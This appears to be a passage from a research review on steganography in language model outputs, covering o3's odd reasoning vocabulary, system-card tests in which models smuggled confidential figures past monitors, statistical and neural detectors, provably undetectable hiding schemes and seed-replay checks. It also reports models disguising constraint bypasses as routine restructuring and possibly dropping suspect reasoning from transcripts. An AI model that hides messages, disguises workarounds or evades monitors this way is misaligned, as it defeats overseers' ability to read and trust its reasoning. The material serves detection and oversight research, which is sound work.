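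nostalgebraist objects that it is hard to see what would count against this view. Illegible reasoning supports it, and legible reasoning can be put down to pressure that outsiders cannot observe. The one case where outsiders know something about the pressure is awkward for Schoen, since OpenAI's safety training acted on o3's written reasoning and made it less legible. That surprised both men.

*OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* offers the most suspicious interpretation, describing o3's reasoning as "clearly optimized for illegibility" to anyone monitoring it. The post speculates that OpenAI rewarded the model for cheating while punishing it for reasoning openly about cheating. If so, the odd words would be an early form of encoded reasoning that developed under pressure from a monitor. They should then appear mostly where the model had something to conceal, and monitors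 should have trouble understanding what it was doing.

The findings fit neither expectation. The words were more common in science questions than in scheming tests. A reply to the post also cites a comparison of how well monitors could infer models' behaviour from their reasoning. They did about as well with o3 as with o4-mini and Kimi K2, and better than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose reasoning looks far cleaner. A badly written text can be easier to interpret correctly than a well-written one that misleads. The reply adds that OpenAI was publicly aware of the danger of training against the chain of thought before o3 came out.

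The evidence therefore favours different explanations for different words. The loops of "disclaim" and "illusions" look like they are left over from training. "Watchers" and "scoreboard" look like drift, and matter more to an auditor because they appear in sentences that make sense. A more direct test would be to replace words such as "vantage" in o3's reasoning with neutral ones and see whether its answers got worse. Outsiders cannot easily run this test because OpenAI does not release the raw reasoning.

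Even a complete explanation of the strange text would not settle whether models hide messages. Anwar and colleagues point out that searching for abnormal text can flag accidents of training and miss hidden messages that look entirely normal.

### Suspicions from public use

In April 2025 the education company Rumi reported that longer answers from OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini contained unusual characters, mainly the narrow no-break space. This character looks like an ordinary space on screen, but software can tell them apart, and Rumi suspected a watermark. OpenAI told the company that the characters were a quirk of large-scale reinforcement learning, not a watermark.

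That explanation is plausible, because typesetters ordinarily use the character to keep a number and its unit on the same line. The choice between the two kinds of space could carry a message only if it varied in places where either would do. An auditor can check this by comparing where the characters appear with where a typesetter would put them. If the positions match, the spaces can carry little hidden information.

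Other cases involve notes that chatbots appeared to write for one another. Adele Lopez collected some in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), a LessWrong post about users whose chatbots had taken on mystical personas. The users posted their chatbots' messages on sites such as Reddit, where other people passed them on to their own chatbots. Some of the notes were written in symbols and some in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. Anyone can decode Base64 with a free tool, so it hides a message only from casual readers.

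These notes are encoded but not steganographic, since the encoding is obvious. A user might also have asked for a secret message, or spent weeks encouraging a persona that would be expected to write one. Nobody can show that the encoding arose unprompted without seeing the whole conversation, which is seldom published with the note.

After Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026, screenshots circulated of agents proposing a private language that people could not read. But the security company Wiz found that the site had no way of checking whether a poster was an agent or a person, and that about 17,000 people were behind its 1.5 million registered agents. The proposals were also in plain English, so they show that a person or a model had the idea of a private language but are not examples of one.

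The clearest recent examples of hidden messages come from tests in which researchers asked for them. In one test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model had to write a conference report and also smuggle out confidential financial figures. Both models tested succeeded, but GPT-5.6 Sol used subtler steganography, while Astra usually left the figures in conspicuous blocks of encoded text. Astra therefore scored better on this measure of how easily a monitor can detect misbehaviour, though OpenAI notes that it was worse at hiding the figures, not less intent on hiding them.

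By contrast, the agents in the Hugging Face incident communicated without anyone asking them to, but mostly openly. None of these cases involved messages that were both unprompted and hidden.

### What the absence of reports is worth

OpenAI looked for steganographic reasoning in GPT-6 Astra before releasing the model in September 2026 and found no evidence of it. Its tests indicated that when a task required written reasoning, Astra could not hide that reasoning in unrelated text.

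One of the card's examples shows how easily a stored trace could suggest otherwise. OpenAI asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse", and told it to think about anything except the question. Its chain of thought described sunlight crossing a wooden desk and a ceramic mug near a window, and Astra then gave the right answer. Someone who found the trace without the instruction might well suspect a code. But a model can recall a fact like this without writing down any steps, so the description probably encoded nothing.

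Euphemism is a more ordinary difficulty. On some impossible coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote explicitly that it was bypassing a constraint, whereas Astra often described the same kind of workaround as normal code restructuring. OpenAI does not think this is necessarily deliberate. A monitor may still miss the workaround, even though the text has no second meaning to decode.

Schulz and colleagues suggest three reasons why nobody has seen steganographic reasoning in a production model. Current training may put little direct pressure on models to hide their reasoning, models may have too little control over what they write in it, or the skill may be hard to learn. Their experiments support the third reason. Lack of control is becoming a weaker explanation. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with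 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5.

How much the absence of reports should reassure anyone depends on how likely a report would be if the behaviour existed. Let p be the probability, before looking, that some deployed model reasons steganographically, and d the probability that someone would then have detected and reported it. After a search that finds nothing, the probability becomes

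p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 10%. The absence of reports lowers the estimate to about 1% if d is 90%, but only to about 8% if d is 20%. These numbers are illustrative because nobody knows d, but there are reasons to think it is well below 90%. Few outsiders can read the raw reasoning of the leading closed models. Developers can, and OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool-using traffic, but monitoring may miss messages hidden with an unfamiliar scheme.

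Transcripts can also look better because a model has stopped writing down its suspect reasoning. In one test that pressured o3 to falsify a log, OpenAI found metagaming in 54.9% of samples from late in reinforcement learning and 2.7% of samples from the released model. The released model also misbehaved far less, so it may really have improved. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya say it may instead have learned to leave such reasoning out, and they were still working on a way to tell which.

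The lack of reports of steganographic reasoning is consistent with experiments, in which models mostly fail at it even when researchers explain how. But several models can write short hidden messages well enough to get past a monitor, so if a deployed model had hidden a few words in an answer in 2026, there is a good chance that nobody would have noticed.

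## What statistical traces does a hidden message leave?

To hide a message in a text, a sender has to choose some characters or words for reasons unrelated to the text's subject, and those choices can change the text's statistics. A program that counts characters or words can therefore find a message that a monitor reading for meaning might miss. An auditor can sometimes detect these changes without being able to read the message.

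### Invisible characters and visible patterns

Computers store text as numbered characters under a standard called Unicode, which includes several characters with no width. A sender can use one of these for 0 and another for 1, and the text will look the same on screen. Yan and colleagues describe other tricks, such as varying the spaces between words or replacing a letter with an identical-looking one from another alphabet.

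An auditor can look for messages hidden in a text's characters or spacing by normalising a copy, which means removing invisible characters, replacing look-alike letters with standard ones and collapsing repeated spaces. A program then compares the copy with the original and lists the differences. Some will be innocent, since Persian spelling and many emoji use zero-width characters. The auditor needs to keep the original because normalising destroys anything hidden this way. Copying and pasting can do the same, so an archive that stores only cleaned-up text may have lost the evidence.

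*STEGOGUARD-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026) tested a scanner for invisible characters on 160 pairs of answers, where one answer in each pair had eight hidden bits. The scanner found all 160 and raised no false alarms. The lack of false alarms is unsurprising because the clean answers contained no suspicious characters.

Patterns in the visible text are harder to search for because there are so many possibilities. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) had three models hide short phrases in 7,200 texts using six rules, including writing the phrase in binary. They first checked for the obvious results of each rule, such as a string of binary digits. They found none in the 400 texts that Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote under the binary rule, yet the same model could recover the phrase from 331 of them.

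In some of these texts, a word with an odd number of letters stood for 1 and a word with an even number stood for 0. One begins "That old union was soon made the first". The word lengths are 4, 3, 5, 3, 4, 4, 3 and 5, which gives 01110011, the ASCII code for "s". The researchers added six checks for patterns in word lengths and initial letters, and these recovered phrases from 706 texts that the original checks had missed.

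An auditor would do worse than these checks, because the researchers already knew which phrase to search for. Even so, the checks missed the phrase in 946 of the 4,821 cases in which a model recovered it. Some of those texts may follow patterns that nobody has thought to check, and in others the hidden phrase may contain a mistake that the receiving model corrected. When Tailor and colleagues changed one character of a hidden phrase, Gemini still returned the original phrase in 44 of 58 cases. So a pattern check that finds nothing rules out only the patterns it covers, and only if the sender applied them accurately.

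### Counting word choices

Suppose a writer normally picks "begin" 70% of the time when either "begin" or "start" would fit. A sender hides a message in this choice by writing "begin" for each 0 and "start" for each 1. If the sender has encrypted the message, about half its bits are 0, so "begin" appears only about 50% of the time.

In 100 such choices the auditor expects 70 uses of "begin" and finds about 50. To judge whether chance could explain the difference, the auditor compares it with the standard deviation, which measures how much the count normally varies:

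√(100 × 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 4.6

The count is 20 too low, or about 4.4 standard deviations. Chance would almost never produce a shortfall this large in a pair of words that the auditor had chosen in advance. (It is less impressive if the auditor tried thousands of pairs and picked the strangest.)

The test needs a lot of text. Dimgba and Williams also hid messages by swapping synonyms, and each answer could carry only one to four bits. With four choices, the auditor in the example would expect 2.8 uses of "begin" and find about 2, which is less than one standard deviation away. The auditor would need at least 25 such answers to collect 100 choices. Of the 160 answers Dimgba and Williams started with, 52 had no word that their scheme could swap.

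The auditor also has to know how often the model normally uses each word. A model may use "begin" more often in essays and "start" more often in computer code, so a change of subject can look like a hidden message. A message made of random bits doesn't change the rate if the model would have used each word half the time anyway. Yan and colleagues also mention synonym schemes designed to preserve word frequencies.

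Counting tests once worked fairly well. *Applying statistical methods to text steganography* (2011) concluded that nearly all effective detection methods were statistical, and that they were highly likely to detect most hiding methods then in use. Language models have since given senders many more choices than a list of synonyms, and a test of one pair of words covers very few of them.

### Measuring how predictable a text is

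An auditor can measure all the word choices at once by running a language model over the text and recording the probability it gave each token that actually appeared. The usual summary is perplexity. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

Perplexity is calculated from the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave them. A text of two tokens with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4. This means that, on average, each token was as hard to predict as a choice among four equally likely tokens.

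*TS-CNN* (2018) describes earlier detectors that computed a text's perplexity and compared it with a fixed threshold. A hidden message can raise the perplexity by forcing the sender into odd word choices, but it does not always do so. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis*, measured the average perplexity of human sentences and of sentences that GPT-2, an early language model, wrote under three hiding schemes.

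| Average perplexity | Tweets | Film reviews | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text, nothing hidden | 946 | 254 | 254 |
| Huffman coding | 635 | 119 | 110 |
| Arithmetic coding | 1,016 | 262 | 242 |
| Adaptive dynamic grouping | 1,100 | 256 | 249 |

Text written with Huffman coding was much more predictable than human text, with lower perplexity, probably because the scheme picks from a pool of the most likely words. A detector that flagged only high perplexity would have missed it. In the reviews and news, the other two schemes produced text whose perplexity was within 5% of human text's. Perplexity varied far more between subjects. Ordinary tweets had nearly four times the perplexity of ordinary reviews, so a threshold suited to film reviews would flag many tweets with no hidden message.

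An average also discards a lot of information. Two texts can have the same perplexity even though one is evenly predictable and the other alternates between clichés and very strange words. Dimgba and Williams therefore recorded how much log-probabilities varied from token to token and from sentence to sentence, and what share of tokens were very unlikely. They did this with two language models and compared the results.

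### Training a detector

A classifier combines several measurements of a text into one score. It learns how much weight to give each measurement from examples labelled "hidden message" or "clean". The auditor then scores each new text and flags those above a chosen threshold.

The first neural detectors learned from the text itself which features to measure. *TS-CNN*, an early example, was built for text that a program had generated from scratch, where the older statistical methods worked poorly. Later detectors used networks that process the words of a sentence in order, and then language models such as BERT that were already trained on large amounts of text. Yan and colleagues reviewed 60 neural detectors published since 2019 and found only five that could use large language models.

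Bai and colleagues compared several generations of detectors on tweets, film reviews and news. For each source they used 10,000 human sentences and 10,000 sentences with hidden messages for each of the three schemes. A detector that guessed at random would be right half the time.

| Detector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Seven earlier neural detectors | 61–82% |
| ChatGPT, shown 32 labelled examples | 49–70% |
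| Llama, without further training | 49–54% |
| Llama, trained on labelled examples | 78–91% |

The trained language models did better on longer texts. Their accuracy was below 80% on sentences of fewer than 10 tokens, at least 90% on those of more than 20, and 100% on those of more than 70.

People wrote the clean sentences behind these figures and a machine wrote the others, so a detector could score well by recognising machine writing, whether or not it contained a message. Bai and colleagues also tested a more general version of their detector on film reviews, using a hiding scheme called Discop, and the detector was right 85% of the time. According to Yan and colleagues, Discop leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged. If so, a detector should find almost no difference between Discop's output and the model's ordinary output, and most of this detector's success probably came from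 telling a machine from a person. That ability is of little use in an archive where a model wrote everything.

Dimgba and Williams avoided this problem by comparing a model's answers with altered versions of the same answers. In November 2026 they reported results for 104 answers from two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, each in a clean version and three versions with hidden messages. The answers were about 64 or 256 tokens long and covered ten topics. They always tested the detector on a topic they had left out of its training.

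Their detector combined 17 measurements with the scan for invisible characters. They rated it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen text with a message scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. They also set a strict threshold, at which the detector flagged one of the 104 clean answers.

| Hiding method | Bits per answer | AUROC | Caught at the strict threshold |
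|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | 8 | 1.00 | 104 of 104 |
| Choice of every token | About 64 or 256 | 0.99 | 51 of 104 |
| Synonyms | 1 to 4 | 0.73 | 1 of 104 |

The scheme that used every token was relatively easy to detect because it hid a bit even where only one continuation was natural, which often meant using an unlikely word. Despite an AUROC of 0.99, the detector missed half of these messages at the strict threshold. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it can be high even when the detector misses many messages at the threshold an auditor would use.

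At that threshold the detector was useless against synonym messages, since it flagged the same number of answers with them as without. A looser threshold caught 72 of the 104 synonym messages but also flagged 35 clean answers. Training a separate detector only on synonym messages raised the AUROC just from 0.73 to 0.74. These messages seem hard to detect because changing a few words leaves very little to measure.

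### Searching with the key and without it

All these methods assume that the auditor lacks the key. Detection is much easier with the key, as watermarks show. In a common type of watermark, a secret key divides the model's vocabulary in half, with a new division for each token. The software then makes the tokens in one half, the favoured tokens, slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can reconstruct the divisions and count the favoured tokens.

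In ordinary text, about half the tokens will be on the favoured list by chance. For 200 tokens, that means an expected count of 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1. If the count is 130, then

z = (130 − 100) / 7.1 ≈ 4.2

where z is the number of standard deviations above the expected count. Unmarked text would score this high less than once in 50,000 tries. A few paragraphs are therefore enough for a confident answer, even though no single word in them looks odd.

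An auditor without the key does not know which tokens to count. With the wrong key, about half the tokens will be on the favoured list, just as in unmarked text. Trying every key is impractical because a 128-bit key has more than 10³⁸ possible values. Overall word counts don't help much, because each word is favoured in some places and unfavoured in others, so the effects largely cancel out.

An auditor who has the key to a hidden message can run the extraction procedure and see whether readable text comes out. Without the key, the auditor can only check whether the text differs from ordinary text, and has to guess which differences matter. Dimgba and Williams had no key and still detected half of the hidden messages that used every token, but only because that scheme distorted the word choices.

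It can be worth searching the archive for the key before testing the texts. Tailor and colleagues, for example, gave their models the hiding rule in the prompt. If a user or another agent gave a model such a rule in writing, those instructions may be in the same logs as the messages.

### Why laboratory scores are too optimistic

A trained detector learns the differences between two sets of texts, and some of those differences are unrelated to hidden messages. For example, Yan and colleagues note that in current experiments the software usually stops writing as soon as it has hidden the last bit, which leaves the text with an unnatural ending. A detector trained on such texts could learn to recognise unfinished sentences. It would then miss messages from a sender who finished the sentence, and flag innocent answers cut off by a length limit. Dimgba and Williams accepted only answers with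 complete endings, which removes this clue.

The test material is also old and narrow. Of the 60 detectors that Yan and colleagues reviewed, 46 were tested on one collection of tweets from 2009, and 43 on one collection of film reviews from 2011. Neither resembles the trace of an agent repairing software. Researchers also choose different models, prompts and measures, so the detectors' published accuracies are hard to compare.

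A detector's performance can fall even when the change seems small. The general detector from Bai and colleagues was 94% accurate on film reviews with messages hidden by arithmetic coding, but 81% accurate on news with the same scheme. It wrongly flagged 53 of 1,000 reviews and 124 of 1,000 news sentences that had no hidden message. A detector trained on only one source performed quite well when the hiding scheme changed to a similar one, but considerably worse when the source changed. Tweets were especially difficult, partly because they are full of fragments that would look suspicious in a review.

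The tests by Dimgba and Williams are more realistic, but only the topic was new to the detector. It had been trained on text from both models and all the hiding schemes. An auditor may be searching for an unknown scheme in text from a model the detector was not trained on, and the paper gives no accuracy for that case.

A detector's results also depend on what share of the texts contain hidden messages. In the main test, three-quarters of the answers did. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of messages it caught with the share of its flags that were correct, was 0.89. A detector that flagged every answer would have scored 0.86. Hidden messages are presumably rare in a real archive, so most of the texts a detector flagged could contain no message even if its false-positive rate were only 1%.

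An auditor can reduce some of these problems by building a test set that matches the archive. To do this, the auditor runs the same model on similar prompts at the same temperature to produce clean answers, then hides known messages in some of them. The auditor can then measure how often the detector misses a message or raises a false alarm on this kind of text. The results are weak evidence about schemes the auditor did not include, and the test may be impossible if the developer has retired the model.

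### Asking a model whether a text looks suspicious

A much simpler method is to give a language model the text and ask whether anything seems wrong. This needs no labelled examples or access to token probabilities, and a modern model may flag a strange word choice that a fixed set of measurements would miss.

The early results were poor. When Bai and colleagues gave an untrained Llama a set of tweets, half with messages hidden by arithmetic coding, it labelled about 96% of them steganographic, including about 96% of those with no hidden message. ChatGPT, with its 32 examples, caught 93% of the film reviews with messages hidden the same way, but it also flagged about 60% of the ordinary reviews. Both models tended to label text as steganographic, so their high detection rates are weak evidence that they could tell the two kinds of text apart.

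Models have improved a great deal since 2024, but hidden messages have improved too. In the experiments by Schulz and colleagues, the monitor detected some clumsy attempts but scored Gemini 3.5 Flash's hidden messages about the same as clean text, so no threshold could reliably separate the two. Tailor and colleagues warn that their monitoring results depend on the monitor model and the clean texts they use for comparison.

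A general monitor is useful for a first pass because it costs little to run and catches careless concealment. A low score is weak evidence that a text has no hidden message, since a competent sender tries to produce a low score. Giving the monitor a specific scheme to check for makes detection much easier, for the same reason that having the key does.

### Who can supply the ordinary text?

Nearly every method here depends on a reference distribution, the statistics of ordinary text with nothing hidden in it. The synonym test needs the 70% rate, the perplexity test needs a normal range, and a classifier needs clean examples. Even a monitor that judges by general impression relies on some idea of what normal writing looks like.

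Anwar and colleagues argue that the search for a reference is circular for a model's written reasoning, because to collect clean traces the auditor must already know which traces contain hidden content, which is what the auditor is trying to find out. Borrowing clean traces from another model may not work, because normal reasoning varies a lot with the model and its training. The odd vocabulary of OpenAI's o3 is an extreme example.

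The seriousness of this objection depends on who might be hiding the message. If an intruder has tampered with the server, the owner can get a clean reference by running the original model on a trusted machine. If a user has asked a model to hide something, other people's ordinary conversations with it can serve as the reference. The circularity arises when the model itself may have learned to hide things, because fresh samples from it might also contain hidden content and the auditor couldn't trust them as a reference.

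An auditor who doesn't know a model's normal word frequencies can still find some hidden messages if they are rare. Suppose a model normally chooses "begin" 70% of the time, but only 50% of the time in the 1% of traces where it uses the word to hide bits. The average over the whole archive is then 69.8%, which is close enough to the true rate to serve as a reference, and a long trace with a hidden message would stand out. But if the model hides bits in every trace, the archive's average is 50% and no trace looks unusual.

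An auditor can also compare two parts of the archive without assuming that either is free of hidden messages, as Schoen and colleagues did when they counted o3's odd words in science questions and in scheming tests. But the two parts may differ only because they cover different subjects, and the comparison fails if the model hides messages equally often in both.

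## Can a hidden message leave no trace in the text?

Every method in the previous section looks for a difference between suspect text and ordinary text. In theory, a sender can remove that difference completely, making the message impossible to find by examining the text. An intruder who controls the server running a model could come close to this today, but it would be much harder for a model to do in its own writing. An auditor with a large archive can still catch senders who leave some difference, and stored random seeds make it possible to catch some of the others.

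### What "undetectable" means

The cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed the standard measure in 1998. Let C(x) be the probability that a source writes the text x when it has nothing to hide, and S(x) the probability that it writes x when it is hiding a message. The relative entropy between the two is

D = Σ C(x) × log₂(C(x) / S(x))

where the sum covers every possible text. A hiding scheme is ε-secure if D is less than ε, and perfectly secure if D is zero.

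A writer might normally choose "begin" over "start" 70% of the time, but only 50% of the time when hiding a message. Each choice then adds 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.5), or about 0.12 bits, to the relative entropy between normal text and text with a hidden message. If the choices are independent, 100 of them add about 12 bits.

Relative entropy limits every detector at once. Suppose a detector wrongly flags a share α of innocent texts and misses a share β of the texts with messages. As Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, explains, D restricts how small both errors can be:

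α × log₂(α / (1 − β)) + (1 − α) × log₂((1 − α) / β) ≤ D

For example, if D is 0.01 bits, no detector with a false-positive rate of 1% can catch more than about 2.7% of the messages.

When D is zero, every text is equally likely to be produced whether or not it hides a message. Any test, including a person's judgement, must therefore flag the same share of texts with messages as of texts without them. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% catches 1% of the hidden messages, no better than flagging texts at random. This applies only to an auditor without the key.

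Perfect security usually requires a random key as long as the message. In 2002 Nicholas Hopper, John Langford and Luis von Ahn proposed a weaker definition that allows a short key. It requires only that no program running in a reasonable time can distinguish text that hides a message from ordinary text with more than a negligible advantage. *Efficient Steganography with Provable Security Guarantees* (2009) defines "negligible" as eventually smaller than 1/p(n) for every positive polynomial p, where n can be thought of as the length of the key. An auditor with unlimited time could still try every key.

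Hopper and his co-authors also proved that such schemes exist if basic cryptography is possible. Rinberg and colleagues restate the result for a detector with a false-positive rate of α. There is a scheme that this detector catches with probability at most α + δ, where δ is the tiny chance of telling the output of the scheme's cryptographic function from true randomness. The scheme in the proof may be very slow. Ker describes a version in which the sender keeps drawing ordinary texts until one matches the message. Matching 20 bits would take about a million draws, so messages must be very short.

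### A message that changes no frequencies

The earlier gardening example shows how D can be zero without so much work. In that example, "morning" followed "Water the tomatoes every" half the time, and "evening" and "day" each followed it a quarter of the time. The sender encrypts the message into bits that look like coin tosses, then writes "morning" for 0, "evening" for 10 and "day" for 11. The bits 01011 become "morning", "evening" and "day" in three such sentences.

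Half of all random bit strings begin with 0, a quarter with 10 and a quarter with 11. The three words therefore appear exactly as often as they would without a message, so counting them can't show that one is there. The message must be encrypted first so that its bits look random. Unencrypted English text in the usual eight-bit code has a 0 at the start of every character, which would make "morning" a little too common.

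The probabilities in this example fit the bits exactly, but most don't. If "begin" has a probability of 70% and "start" 30%, writing one for 0 and the other for 1 changes how often each appears. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, solved this problem for any distribution that the sender knows. A coupling is a joint distribution of message bits and words that preserves the probabilities of both. For instance, the sender could write "begin" for every 0, and for a 1 write "start" 60% of the time and "begin" 40%. "Begin" then appears in 50% + 20% = 70% of cases. A receiver who sees "begin" can't yet be sure of the bit and needs later words to determine it.

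The researchers proved that a scheme is perfectly secure if and only if it uses a coupling. They tested their construction, iMEC, on the language model GPT-2 and on models that generate speech and images. Its measured divergence from ordinary output was no larger than the computer's rounding error. Three earlier methods, including arithmetic coding, diverged by many orders of magnitude more on realistic text, speech and images. The researchers conclude that statistical steganalysis may have little value under Cachin's assumptions.

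*Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) reports that iMEC recovers some bits incorrectly and is too slow to use easily with a model's full vocabulary. These problems affect the sender and receiver but don't make the text easier to detect.

Specialists used to doubt that a message could be hidden without a trace in complex material such as digital media. Ker asked in 2010 whether it was realistic to know the exact distribution of cover material, and *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* described perfectly secure schemes for such complex material as unlikely ever to exist. Nobody can write down the exact probability of a photograph, but a language model computes the probability of every token it might write. An archive of model output is therefore unusually good cover, because the sender may be able to run the program that ordinarily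 produces it.

### Which senders could do it

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues assume that the sender and receiver share a secret key, that the sender knows the exact distribution of ordinary text, and that the text reaches the receiver unchanged. The sender must also control which token comes next. An intruder on the server can meet all these conditions, since the server computes the probabilities and picks each token. A person running a downloadable model at home can meet them too.

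A model that hides messages in its own text is less able to keep them secret. Two copies of a model could share a convention that they learned in training or took from their prompts. But the developer has the same weights (the numbers that define the model) and often the same prompts, so the convention stays secret only as long as the developer doesn't find it.

Knowing the distribution is harder. The model computes its probabilities before each token, but it may not be able to use those numbers in a further calculation. It would also need the probabilities it would have had with no message to hide, which may differ from the ones it has while hiding a message.

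The model's lack of control over sampling is probably the biggest obstacle, because separate software picks each word from the model's probabilities. To send "day" reliably, the model would have to raise the word's probability from 1/4 to nearly 1. A single stored answer would still look normal, since "day" fits the sentence. But an auditor who could still run the model could repeat the prompt with many seeds. A model with no hidden message would write "day" in about a quarter of the answers, while this one would write it in nearly all of them. The auditor would have to know that the word should vary, however, because models often give one word a probability near 1 even when they aren't hiding a message.

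A sender may be able to match the statistics of ordinary text exactly without knowing the exact probabilities behind it. Ryabko and Ryabko (2008), in *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems*, built perfectly secure schemes for sources in which each symbol depends only on a fixed number of earlier ones. All the sender needs to know about the probabilities is an upper limit on that number. This is unlikely to help with a chatbot, whose next word can depend on thousands of earlier ones.

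Experiments suggest that current models are far from this kind of precision when they work from a prompt. Tailor and colleagues told models to spell a message with the first letters of alternate sentences, which is much easier than matching a probability distribution. Gemini 3.5 Flash placed every letter correctly in 338 of 400 texts and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 262, but GPT-5.4-mini did so in only 17, mostly because its answers had too few sentences. None of these was its developer's strongest model, and training might produce better results.

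### What a large archive gives the auditor

If hiding is imperfect, even slightly, the auditor gains from every additional text. Suppose the archive contains n choices between "begin" and "start", and the sender uses m of them to hide bits. The normal rate of "begin" is p, and the rate in the choices that carry bits is q. The sender then changes the total count by m(p − q). Chance alone normally changes it by about √(n × p × (1 − p)), so the size of the change in standard deviations is

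z = m(p − q) / √(n × p × (1 − p))

Let r = m/n be the embedding rate, the share of choices that carry hidden bits. Squaring both sides gives

z² = n × r² × (p − q)² / (p × (1 − p))

The evidence therefore grows with the number of choices times the square of the embedding rate. To keep z constant, the sender can increase m only in proportion to √n. This is the square-root law, which Ker conjectured in 2005 and first proved in 2006. He also proved the other half of the law, that every detector eventually becomes unreliable if m grows more slowly than √n.

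With p = 0.7 and q = 0.5, a sender with 10,000 choices can use about 229 of them before the count changes by one standard deviation. With a million choices, the limit is about 2,291. An archive 100 times larger therefore lets the sender hide only 10 times as much at the same risk, so the embedding rate has to fall from 2.3% to 0.23%. If the sender kept the rate at 2.3%, the count would change by 10 standard deviations, and an auditor who knew the normal rate would almost certainly notice.

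The law also holds for some material in which neighbouring elements depend on one another, as words do. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* reports experiments on three real hiding methods, and Ker writes that the detectors of the time performed as the law predicts. But *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) warns that the law doesn't apply to every model of steganography. With a perfectly secure scheme, an archive 100 times larger can hold 100 times as much hidden data, because hiding it leaves no evidence to accumulate.

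A short key also makes a hidden message easier to detect. In Ker's model, the receiver uses the key to find the places that carry the message. If there are few possible keys, an auditor with enough computing power can test the set of places that each key selects. A faint signal is much clearer in the right set, which leaves out the places that carry no message. Ker showed that the square-root law protects the sender only if the key grows at least in proportion to the message.

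More data reduces the auditor's random error but doesn't correct a wrong estimate of the normal rate. In the archive with a million choices, the sender who uses 2,291 of them lowers the rate of "begin" by about 0.05 percentage points. A slight change in what users ask about could easily lower it as much. So a huge archive helps only if the auditor knows the normal rate very precisely, and the practical classifiers described earlier are far from that precise.

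The auditor must also decide how to combine evidence from many answers, which Ker calls pooled steganalysis. A sender might spread a message thinly over thousands of answers or put it all in a few. Averaging the scores of all the answers is better for detecting a thinly spread message, while looking at the highest scores is better for detecting a concentrated one. Rinberg and colleagues add that an intruder might use only one customer's answers, or only the first token of each answer, so no single way of pooling suits every case.

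### Replaying the choice of each token

An auditor who has the random seeds can still catch a server that hides data with a perfectly secure scheme. Suppose the software should draw a number between 0 and 1 and write "morning" if it is below 0.5, "evening" if it is between 0.5 and 0.75, and "day" if it is higher. The stored seed produces 0.62, so the answer should contain "evening". If the archived answer contains "day" instead, the seed did not determine the word.

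Even if the word frequencies in the archive are flawless, the auditor can use the seed to check the text much more strictly. The word "day" had a probability of 1/4 without the seed, but close to zero with it. In the three-word example, a word chosen to encode the message would match the one the seed produces only 3/8 of the time, so the chance that ten such words would all match is about 1 in 18,000.

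The trusted machine can process the stored prompt and answer together and compute the probabilities at every position in a single pass, without generating the answer again. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that this is often three to five times as fast as generating the text. It also prevents one mismatch from making the rest of the comparison diverge.

Replay is difficult because the order in which a graphics chip adds numbers can change the last digits of the sum. When two tokens are almost tied, that can change which one the model picks. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers, even though the software always picked the top-scoring token. In their own experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched on replay. Where tokens differed, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives.

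With the check in place, an intruder can hide a message only in these near-ties. Rinberg and colleagues calculated how much an intruder could send this way without using any token that the check would reject. A position where the check accepts only one token carries nothing, and a position where it accepts two carries at most one bit. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, the check reduced what an intruder could leak to less than 0.5% of what was otherwise possible. Stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about a day. The paper gives the false-positive rate inconsistently, as below 1% in its abstract and 0.01% in its list of contributions.

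The 0.5% figure is an upper limit however clever the intruder is, so it is more useful than a detection rate against one known attack. But it depends on the prompts, and the researchers used 500 from ordinary conversations. They note that an intruder could look for prompts that produce more near-ties.

In October 2026 Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues measured how often honest answers fail an exact match. Between 0.40% and 1.75% of tokens differed, depending on the model, but 41% to 87% of complete answers contained at least one mismatch. An auditor who treated every mismatch as an attack would wrongly flag all of those answers.

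Their method looks at how close the choice was. Honest mismatches were common in near-ties and affected fewer than 0.1% of tokens where the seed's choice had won by the widest margins. For several margins, the researchers used honest traffic to put an upper limit q on the share of answers with a mismatch at least that wide. The evidence starts at 1, and each new answer multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q)

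Here A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 otherwise, and λ controls how strongly the method reacts. With q = 0.1 and λ = 5, a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 5.5 and an answer without one halves it. In honest traffic these factors average 1, so the evidence has no tendency to grow. An alarm sounds when the evidence, averaged over all the margins, reaches 200. The chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts, provided that the prompts and the server setup stay like those used to measure q.

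The researchers compared this way of pooling scores with a simpler alarm that sounded at the first token in the most suspicious class defined by Rinberg and colleagues, who had left open how to combine the scores. Against an intruder without the seed, the simpler alarm flagged every innocent stream of answers and none of the malicious ones. The pooling method caught every malicious stream and raised no false alarms.

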